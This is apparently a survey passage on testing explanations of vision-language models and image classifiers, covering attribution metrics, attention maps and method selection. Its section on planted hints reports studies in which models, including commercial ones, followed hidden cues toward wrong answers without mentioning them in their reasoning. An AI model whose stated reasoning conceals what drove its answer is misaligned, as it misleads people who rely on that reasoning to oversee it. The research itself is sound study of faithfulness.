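A vision-language model takes an image and a text, usually a question, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there is no fixed list of class scores for a heatmap to explain. Each token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far. The evidence for an answer may be in the image, the question or both. Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this chain of thought as an explanation. Researchers therefore test both the scores that trace an answer to parts of the input and the chain of thought.

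### Deletion and insertion for written answers

For a classifier, deletion and insertion track the probability of one class. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, instead let the model write its full response once, including the reasoning. They then measure how likely the model is to write the same response when parts of the input are missing:

$$f(X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(y_t \mid X, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

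Here $X$ is the altered input, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the recorded response. The result is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so a response doesn't score lower just for being long. In the image-only version, the tester blurs image patches in order of their scores. In the joint version, the tester ranks patches and question words together and replaces the words with a padding token that stands for blank space. Yuan and colleagues rescale each curve to run between 0 and 1.

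Averaging over the whole response can hide the image's effect on a single important word. If the image affects only one token out of 100, and that token's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.09, the score falls by about 2%. Rescaling stretches this drop to the full range, so the areas under the curves compare orders of removal but don't show how much the image mattered. The model also uses earlier words in the response to predict later ones. If the recorded reasoning contains "there are two dogs", the model can still predict the answer "two" after the dogs are removed from the picture.

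Yuan and colleagues' own attribution method, VTRACE, traces evidence that reaches the answer through the reasoning. It first estimates a matrix $W$ of direct contributions from each token to each later one, then adds up the contributions over every possible route:

$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose an image patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to each of two words in the reasoning, and each of those words contributes 0.4 to the answer. The patch's total contribution is $0.1 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, five times its direct contribution. In one real example, a patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution and 2nd when VTRACE also counted its contributions through the reasoning.

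The comparison covered eight methods and six benchmarks of visual reasoning. The table gives results for five of them, applied to the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention, FlashTrace follows the reasoning back a limited number of steps, and ReAGent replaces words with plausible alternatives.

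| Method | Image-only insertion (higher is better) | Image-only deletion (lower is better) | Joint insertion (higher is better) | Joint deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.665 | 0.379 | 0.660 | 0.159 |
| FlashTrace | 0.618 | 0.417 | 0.629 | 0.178 |
| AttnLRP | 0.612 | 0.419 | 0.615 | 0.191 |
| Attention rollout | 0.627 | 0.444 | 0.604 | 0.241 |
| ReAGent | 0.543 | 0.482 | 0.368 | 0.315 |

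VTRACE came first on all six benchmarks in both the image-only and joint versions. In the image-only version, it raised the insertion area by 6.8% on average and lowered the deletion area by 9.3%, compared with the best competing method on each benchmark. In the joint version, the improvements were 7.1% and 18.0%.

One step of VTRACE might give it an unfair advantage in the joint test. This step rescales the image scores according to how much the response's likelihood falls when the whole image or the whole question is blank, which is close to what the test measures. But removing the step lowered the joint insertion area only from 0.610 to 0.602, whereas removing the indirect routes lowered it to 0.470. The lack of a random order in the comparison is a bigger gap in the evidence, because without one we can't tell how far any method is above chance.

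### When the question is enough

In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) object to testing explanations by removing evidence from the image alone. A model may answer "yes" to "Is there a tennis racket?" without needing the picture. Blurring the racket then changes nothing, and a map that marks it perfectly gets a poor deletion score. They ranked explanation methods once by removing patches and once by removing words, and the two rankings were unrelated (Kendall's tau of −0.06). They attribute this to the metrics, but a method could also be good at scoring patches and bad at scoring words.

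Their alternative measures how far the image and the text work together. For deletion, it is

$$f(\text{both removed}) - f(\text{image removed}) - f(\text{text removed}) + f(\text{original})$$

where each removal takes away only the highest-scoring parts. If the model needs both kinds of evidence to be confident, the result is $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$. If either is enough, it is $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$. The full metric averages this with a matching calculation for insertion. It rewards evidence that only works in combination, so a faithful explanation of a model that answered from the question alone would still score badly.

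On this metric, AttnLRP and attention rollout did best of the eight methods, averaging 0.102 and 0.101. Two methods designed for vision-language models averaged 0.081 each, and random scores averaged 0.073.

### How far attention shows what the model used

Attention maps take little extra compute because the model already calculates the weights. A weight measures how much a token drew from an image patch, but not whether the answer would have changed without that patch. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests attention maps by asking the model to point at an object and checking whether the map is high at that location. It also greys out the eighth of the image that the map ranks highest and counts how many correct answers change.

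The paper's own method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether it contains the object. Each cell's score is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and its column. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. In the first column, a score of 0.5 is chance level. The other two columns use questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and everyday scenes (GQA).

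| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention from the best layer beat random regions on TextVQA but not on GQA, and it was below chance at matching the model's pointing. The pointing test may favour AnswerMap, since both involve asking the model where an object is. The deletion test doesn't have this problem, and occlusion did almost as well as AnswerMap on it.

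Attention weights are still useful if a method learns how to combine them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different importance scores predict the effect of hiding image regions. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the average of all attention weights reached 0.40, not far above random scores at 0.31. A linear formula with a learned weight for each attention head reached 0.72, about the same as AttnLRP at 0.71, and ran about 100 times faster. Training can also make attention more informative. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions selected by a component trained to find visual evidence lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

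A sharp attention map does not indicate that the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct. Yet hiding the most-attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the models needed information from those patches. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models often attend to the right evidence even when they answer wrongly.

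Rollout's results depend heavily on the test. It performed close to random in *AnswerMap* and near the top in Ky and colleagues' comparison. On MMMU, it ranked second for image-only insertion but sixth of eight for deletion.

### Planting a hint

An experimenter can run a known-answer experiment on written reasoning by adding a cue that changes the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Each question had one version with a cue favouring the right answer and another with a cue favouring the wrong one. Some cues were in the text, such as a written hint or asterisks around an option, and others were in the image, such as a thicker box around one object. When the model's answer followed the cue, its reasoning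 counted as faithful only if it named the cue as a factor.

Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, named the cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did. Even the better models mentioned image cues less often than text cues. Some responses reasoned correctly toward the right answer and then abruptly gave the wrong one. Such a break can alert a reader to an influence that the model never mentions.

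*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that mention a cue are also better at resisting it. It used 50 pictures of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B described correctly without cues. When marks in the image suggested a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times and didn't mention the marks in 40 of those cases. When a written hint suggested the same wrong answer as well, the model chose it 49 times and mentioned neither cue in only 6 of those cases. The model mentioned cues more often but also made more errors. In 35 of the 49 errors, it mentioned the written hint but not the marks.

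Newer commercial models also followed the cues. With both cues on the polygon pictures, GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer in 12 of 34 cases and mentioned neither cue in 6 of those 12. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 15 of 36 cases and mentioned neither cue in 2 of those 15. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose it in 20 of 42 cases and always mentioned a cue. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that newer models can also be influenced by cues they don't mention.

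### Changing the evidence that the model cites

Planted hints reveal omissions. To check what an explanation does contain, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, alter the evidence it cites:

1. Ask the model a question about an image, then ask it to explain its answer.
2. Pick out a visual feature that the explanation cites, such as the strings of a racket.
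3. Use an image editor to change that feature, and check that the rest of the picture has stayed much the same.
4. Ask again, and have a language model judge whether the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edited image.

The answer can stay the same if other evidence still supports it, but the explanation must not cite strings that are no longer in the image. On 300 questions, with up to two edits each, six models passed between 44% and 60% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring highest. After the first edit, Gemini's answers were consistent with the new image 71% of the time and its explanations 61%. Two people who checked 100 of the edits agreed on 88, and the automatic judge matched them on 83 of those. With a different judge, Gemini's overall score fell from 60% to 54%.

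A model that still mentions strings may have misread the edited picture, so a failure doesn't prove that its explanation is unfaithful. Ding and colleagues don't treat a pass as proof of faithfulness either. A model could describe both pictures correctly and still have reached its answers in some other way.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let a model reason about one picture, then replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 88.8% of questions correctly when given only the second picture, but 34.1% after a swap. When the request to look again came from the user instead, accuracy was 85.4%. The model could therefore use the new picture, but the sentence in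 its own reasoning didn't lead it to do so. Images don't normally change in the middle of a response, so the experiment doesn't show how often models write such sentences without rechecking the image in ordinary use.

### Editing the reasoning

If a model's stated reasoning leads to its answer, changing the reasoning should change the answer. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason with visual information as well as text, and found that corrupting the visual part of the reasoning left accuracy nearly unchanged. Text had more influence in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), where starting the model off with wrong reasoning lowered accuracy and made the final answer contradict the stated reasoning more often.

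When editing a model's reasoning changes its answer, the cause may be an answer stated in the reasoning rather than the steps. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. The model got 3 right with its original reasoning, and 30 right with reasoning it had written for the same pictures without the cues. It got 38 right with only the answer from the run without cues, and 1 right with the reasoning from that run but no stated answer. Much of the benefit apparently came from being told an answer. The reasoning without the answer was mostly generic, so more informative steps might have helped.

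Balasubramanian and colleagues object to this kind of test because edited reasoning is unlike anything the model would write itself. They add that a hidden factor could produce both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning might then describe that factor correctly without causing the answer.

### A metric that scored below chance

A common metric removes one reasoning step at a time and averages how much the probability of the answer changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the reasoning is faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared this metric with human labels for 633 pieces of reasoning. Given one faithful and one unfaithful example, the metric scored the faithful one higher only 34.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. The test used text-only questions, so nobody knows yet whether the same reversal occurs in vision-language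 models.

The likely reason is redundancy. A model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so removing the step changes little. Correct answers averaged 0.230 on the metric when the reasoning was faithful and 0.405 when it was made up afterwards. Redundancy makes deletion tests misleading in the same way, and reasoning about images can have redundant steps too.

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, human labels can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because people see only the text. But Angdembay and colleagues also found the reversal in cases where a planted hint had changed the answer, and identifying those cases doesn't require anyone to judge the text.

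### Which criteria carry over

The same definition of **faithfulness** applies to scores for patches and words, once the tester has fixed the response and decided whether to remove parts of the image, the text or both. Written reasoning has no scores to correlate with changes in the output, so it needs new definitions. The experiments above use several: whether the text mentions a cue that changed the answer, whether it stays consistent when the cited evidence changes, and whether the answer depends on the written steps. A model can meet one definition and fail another, so researchers should state which one they used.

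Some papers also use "faithful" to mean accurate about the image. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) calls a reasoning step visually faithful if the image supports it, and notes that this makes sense only for steps that describe what the model sees. A step's accuracy about the image doesn't show whether it affected the answer, since an accurate step can have no effect and a false one can determine the answer.

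**Sensitivity** can also be measured for heatmaps, but for text it requires a distance based on meaning rather than shared words. "The car is red" and "the car is not red" share almost all their words, while two paraphrases may share few. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so a tester first has to measure how much the text varies when the image stays the same.

**Complexity** is the hardest to transfer. Entropy can measure it when an explanation assigns scores to patches and words, but a paragraph of reasoning has no such scores. Length could be used instead, but reasoning can be short because it omits the cue that decided the answer. In Angdembay and colleagues' data, the number of steps identified unfaithful reasoning only slightly better than chance, at 57.5%.

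## Using the criteria to choose a method

Faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity scores don't point to one best method, because the metrics disagree and the rankings change with the model and the images. The scores can still rule out poor candidates and help a team compare the rest on the model it needs to explain. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the question, who will use the answer and what they will do with it.
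2. Drop the methods that can't answer the question, can't run on the model or take too long.
3. Score the remaining methods on the actual model, together with a random map and an edge detector.
4. Use several metrics for each criterion that matters, and report where they disagree.
5. Plant one shortcut and check which methods find it.
6. Choose with weights that follow from the question, and publish the settings with the map.

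### Starting from the question

Sometimes the first step shows that a heatmap is unnecessary. For example, a hospital that already suspects the scanner mark can test its effect directly. A heatmap is more useful when staff don't know what to suspect and want a list of regions to investigate.

The question also determines which kind of image change the map should describe. Han and colleagues, who proved that no method is best for every neighbourhood, advise users to pick the method whose neighbourhood matches the changes they care about. In a linear model where one patch has a weight of 0.6 and a brightness of 0.5, gradients and SmoothGrad give the patch a score of 0.6, the effect per unit of brightness. With a black baseline, occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients give it 0.3, the drop in output when the patch turns black.

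Han and colleagues also propose that when the model itself is linear, an explanation should recover its weights. They therefore recommend gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous inputs, such as pixel values, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for inputs that are either present or absent. The advice for continuous inputs suits someone asking about small changes in brightness, but someone asking how much the patch contributed needs the answer 0.3, even though brightness is continuous.

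Removal can also miss an effect completely. If the output is $\sin(2\pi x)$ and $x$ is 1, setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output at 0, so occlusion gives $x$ no credit even though the output varies between those two values of $x$.

The test has to match the question too. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features each method ranked lowest, which should hardly affect the output if the method is good. When they set these features to zero, occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A team could make either group win through its choice of test, so it should choose the test before seeing any scores.

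### Narrowing the list

Some methods can be ruled out immediately. Attention rollout can't explain why a model chose one class over another, because it produces the same map for every class. A hospital that can reach a supplier's model only through a web service has no access to gradients, so it needs a method that works without them, such as occlusion, RISE, LIME or KernelSHAP. For transformers, Klein and colleagues recommend Chefer and colleagues' method over layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't keep the total score constant across the layers of these models.

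Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Faithfulness*, propose to make such facts easy to look up. Their "saliency card" is a standard summary of one attribution method, similar to the documentation that some researchers publish with models and data sets. A card describes the method on nine dimensions. Some concern how the method works, some how its maps respond to changes in the image or the model, and some how people perceive the maps. Four of the dimensions are especially useful for narrowing the list:

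| Dimension | Example from Boggust and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Two runs of LIME on the same skin lesion can produce different maps |
| Dependence on settings | A bone fracture often appears as a black line, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives it no credit |
| Access to the model | LIME can compare a convolutional network with a random forest, but Grad-CAM can't |
| Speed | Guided backpropagation is orders of magnitude faster than XRAI, which scores many overlapping regions; this matters for video |

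Boggust and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not a productive goal, because any heatmap must leave out most of what the model does. They prefer to split it into narrower properties that users can trade against each other. Such trade-offs work well for practical properties, but they are riskier when the property is whether a map depends on what the model has learned. For instance, they suggest that someone who compares images rather than models might choose guided backpropagation. That method did badly in the randomisation tests, which is a reason for caution whichever comparison the user wants to make.

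A card describes a method in general, but the method's performance depends on the model and the images. Cards can therefore shorten the list of candidate methods, but choosing among those left still requires testing them on the model and images in question.

### Testing the remaining methods

Metrics use different scales, so it helps to compare each score with that of a control. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, do this with a skill score from weather forecasting:

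$$S = \frac{q - q_r}{q^* - q_r}$$

Here $q$ is the method's score on a metric, $q_r$ is the score of a random map, and $q^*$ is the perfect score. If a method has a deletion area of 0.3, a random map has 0.5 and the perfect score is 0, the skill is 0.4. A skill of 0 means the method did no better than the random map.

An edge detector and a blurred copy of each map are useful further controls.

The number of test images also matters. If one method beats another on 60% of 50 images, the result is only 1.4 standard errors above an even split and could easily be chance. With 200 images, the same 60% is 2.8 standard errors above, which is fairly strong evidence that the first method wins more often. The team should report the win rate as well as the average scores.

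Metrics for the same criterion should measure different things, as deletion and insertion do. Entropy and the Gini index are too similar to be useful together.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend some checks before anyone treats the disagreement as real:

- Do both methods explain the same output, and do they score parts of the same size?
- Do they use the same baseline and the same definition of a missing part?
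- How large is each method's approximation error, measured against a run with many more samples?

Han and colleagues also warn that LIME's usual software fits a formula to a set of altered images without testing it on others, so the formula can overfit when the set is small. Testing it on altered images left out of the fitting would reveal this.

Sarpong and Commey also ask researchers to publish these choices with every heatmap, because the scores are meaningless without them. For images, they consider a black baseline almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image.

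A watermark can serve as the planted shortcut, as in the known-answer experiments. Sarpong and Commey describe the same kind of test for text classifiers, with a telltale word instead of a watermark. The team should also test watermarked images on a model that doesn't use the watermark, since several common methods highlight such cues anyway.

### A worked example with climate maps

Bommer and colleagues followed much of this procedure, though without a planted shortcut. Their data came from a climate model that simulated the world's temperatures from 1920 to 2080 forty times, with slightly different starting conditions each time. They trained two networks to identify the decade from a map of one year's temperatures. A fully connected network, which treats the map as a list of numbers, was right about 67% of the time, and a small convolutional network was right about 71% of the time.

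The explanation methods differed on which regions mattered. For the year 2068, DeepLIFT SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation gave opposite signs to some areas. To choose between methods, Bommer and colleagues calculated skill scores for five properties, with two metrics for each, on 50 maps. The table shows the results for the fully connected network.

| Property | Skill scores |
|---|---|
| Stability | 0.85 to 0.93 for every method |
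| Faithfulness | Up to 0.6, with gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation ahead |
| Complexity | Low for every method on entropy, and up to 0.47 on the Gini index |
| Localisation in the North Atlantic | Low for every method |
| Response to randomised weights | 0.58 to 0.99, with gradients and SmoothGrad ahead |
| Response to a different class | 0.10 to 0.58 |

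(The last two rows are the two metrics for one property.)

Bommer and colleagues then decided that the task required explanations that were stable across simulations, concise without losing faithfulness, and sensitive to randomising the model's weights. They gave localisation less importance because it makes sense only if researchers know in advance which region should matter. All the methods were about equally stable, so the choice depended on the other properties. They chose a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and advised adding SmoothGrad for a second view because its explanations change more when the weights are randomised.

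The scores narrowed the choice but did not single out this method. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored about as well, and Bommer and colleagues describe their chosen version as theoretically equivalent to gradient times input. The result also holds for only one network. On the convolutional network, DeepLIFT SHAP scored lower on faithfulness, and stability varied much more between methods.

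Some skill scores, such as the one for stability, need careful reading. Bommer and colleagues drew a new random map for every altered input, which makes the control extremely unstable and easy to beat.

The low entropy scores have a similar cause. Bommer and colleagues attribute them to the noisiness of climate data, but the logarithm in the formula also contributes. Each temperature map has 13,680 cells, and a random map has an entropy of about 9.3. A map with credit spread equally over a tenth of the cells has an entropy of $\ln 1368$, about 7.2, so its skill is only 0.23. The same map has a Gini index of 0.9, compared with about 0.33 for a random map, so its skill on that measure is 0.85.

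The faithfulness correlation was also a poor test for gradients, which had negative skill on it. The metric replaces cells with other values, while a gradient gives the effect per unit of change. Han and colleagues warn about this mismatch between method and test.

The chosen method can miss evidence because it multiplies by the input. Bommer and colleagues rescaled the temperatures so that an average temperature became 0. Methods that multiply by the input therefore assign no importance to a region with an average temperature, even if the network uses the lack of warming there as evidence.

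Bommer and colleagues conclude from the final map that the network depends heavily on a cool patch in the North Atlantic. Yet every method had a low localisation score for that region, so most of the highest values in their maps were elsewhere. Replacing the temperatures in the North Atlantic and running the network again would test the conclusion directly.

### How the weights decide the winner

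Published rankings can help with the shortlist, but the top-ranked method depends on how much weight each criterion gets. The table uses Klein and colleagues' average ranks for 2D images across two convolutional networks and a transformer. The ranks compare 17 methods, and lower is better. The last three columns give weighted averages of these ranks, with the weights listed in the order faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity.

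| Method | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Complexity | Equal weights | 40%, 40%, 20% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | about 4 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

When the three criteria are weighted equally, Integrated Gradients scores well above Expected Gradients and ties with DeepLIFT. When complexity is left out, Expected Gradients ranks first. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, Integrated Gradients overtakes Expected Gradients once complexity has about 17% of the weight, and DeepLIFT SHAP scores higher than both when complexity has roughly 10% to 30%.

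With equal weights, complexity, the least trustworthy criterion, determines the result here, even though the weighting looks neutral. The complexity metrics give worse scores to compact regions that people can describe easily, and last place on them accounts for almost two thirds of Expected Gradients' total. An auditor, who needs to see small influences, has good reason to give complexity no weight, while someone who wants a few pixels to inspect by hand could justify a higher weight.

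Average ranks also hide disagreement between metrics. Integrated Gradients ranked first on two of the six sensitivity metrics and between 11th and 13th on the other four, so its average of 8.3 doesn't describe its result on any of them. A team should therefore try several reasonable sets of weights. If the top-ranked method changes, the team can either keep two methods or return to the question and decide which criterion matters more.

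### Combining explanations

Instead of choosing one map, a team can average several. Bhatt and colleagues support this by proving that the averaged map's error, meaning its distance from the ideal explanation, is no greater than the mean error of the individual maps. The averaged map can still be worse than the best individual map. If one of two maps is exactly right and the other has an error of 1, their average has an error of 0.5, so a user who could identify the right map would do better to keep it. Averaging helps most when the methods are not closely related.

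Averaging can also make an explanation more complex. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features, where the maps are (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each map has only one nonzero value, so its entropy is 0, the lowest possible. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the highest possible for two features.

To avoid this, they propose two algorithms that search for a combination no more complex than any of the original maps. One starts from each original map and from the average, changes one feature at a time, and keeps a change only if it lowers the entropy. The other takes every pair of maps, finds the mixture with the lowest entropy, and repeats the search on the results.

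In the two-feature example, the second algorithm returns one of the original maps, because every mixture has a higher entropy. The same is true of any two maps with only positive scores and equal totals. Mixing can lower the entropy when scores have opposite signs. For example, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) average to (1, 0). The entropy falls here because averaging cancels out the second feature's scores, which the methods disagree on, and low entropy doesn't show that cancelling them was right.

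Bhatt and colleagues also look for the mixture of two methods with the lowest sensitivity, and by their argument all the weight goes to the less sensitive method. Combining methods to optimize a single criterion can therefore amount to choosing one of them. Where methods disagree, showing their maps side by side gives the user more information than averaging them.

### Optimising an explanation for chosen weights

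Instead of choosing among existing methods, Tadesse and colleagues calculate the map that best meets the user's weights. They minimise

$$\lambda_F L_F + \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_S L_S + \lambda_C L_C$$

where $L_F$, $L_R$, $L_S$ and $L_C$ are their penalties for unfaithfulness, instability, lack of smoothness and complexity. The user sets the weights $\lambda$. An auditor could raise $\lambda_F$, and someone who asks "what if" questions could raise $\lambda_R$.

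The main argument for this approach is that it gives more control than changing the settings of an existing method, which doesn't always have the intended effect. SmoothGrad should become more stable as the noise increases, but for the function $x^3$ it returns $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With $\sigma = 1$, the scores at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ rise from 3 and 12 to 6 and 15. The gap between them is still 9, so the explanation is no more stable, and both scores are further from the gradient. For $e^x$, the same noise multiplies every score by about 1.65, which makes the explanation worse on both criteria. Tadesse and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on these kinds of functions, and their own method achieved better compromises between the two criteria.

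The method's design partly guarantees that result, because they judged the explanations by the same formulas that the method minimises. Most of the comparisons used simple functions of three inputs. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, they checked that a faster version of the calculation approached the exact one, and showed example maps. They did not test whether people used the maps more successfully.

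The method also inherits the weaknesses of its definitions, including the use of the gradient as the standard of faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of properties are slow to compute. Because optimisers can exploit a metric, a team should test an optimised map with metrics that weren't used to produce it.

### Models built to be interpretable

The last alternative is to change the model. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer and colleagues) lists several kinds of network that supply their own explanations, including those that compare an image with typical examples and those that reason through recognisable concepts. B-cos networks produce heatmaps instead. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes them as replacing ordinary linear layers with layers that push the weights to align with the input.

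An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit also scales the result down when the input and the weights point in different directions. To respond strongly, the unit has to learn weights that resemble the patterns it detects. For any one image, the whole network then acts like a single set of weights $W(x)$, with the output

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up to the output. The explanation comes from the model's own calculation, so the user doesn't have to pick an attribution method or a baseline.

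The calculation is exact for the image in question, but $W(x)$ changes when the image changes, so the breakdown doesn't always predict how a change to the image would affect the output. For example, $x^2$ can be written as $x \times x$, with the first $x$ as the weight. At $x = 3$ the weight is 3 and the contribution is 9, but the slope is 6. Someone who used the weight to predict the effect of a small change would get half the true value.

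The exact form does not make a model interpretable by itself either. Wróbel and colleagues show that the layers of an ordinary vision transformer have the same form, apart from added constants, but maps made directly from its combined weights often contain grid patterns caused by cutting the image into patches. Their method, DAVE, reduces these patterns by averaging the weights over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. The case for B-cos networks therefore depends on whether alignment makes their weights meaningful. Researchers can test this with a planted shortcut, just as they would test an attribution method.

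The practical objection to a B-cos network is that it can't explain why the classifier a hospital already uses made a mistake, because it is a different model. Wróbel and colleagues mention a technique that converts a trained network to the B-cos form by further training, with a fraction of the computation needed to start again. The converted network still has new weights and may make different errors, so the hospital would have to check its accuracy again before using it. A B-cos network is easiest to justify for a team that hasn't yet chosen its model, or one that has to explain every decision and can replace its current model.
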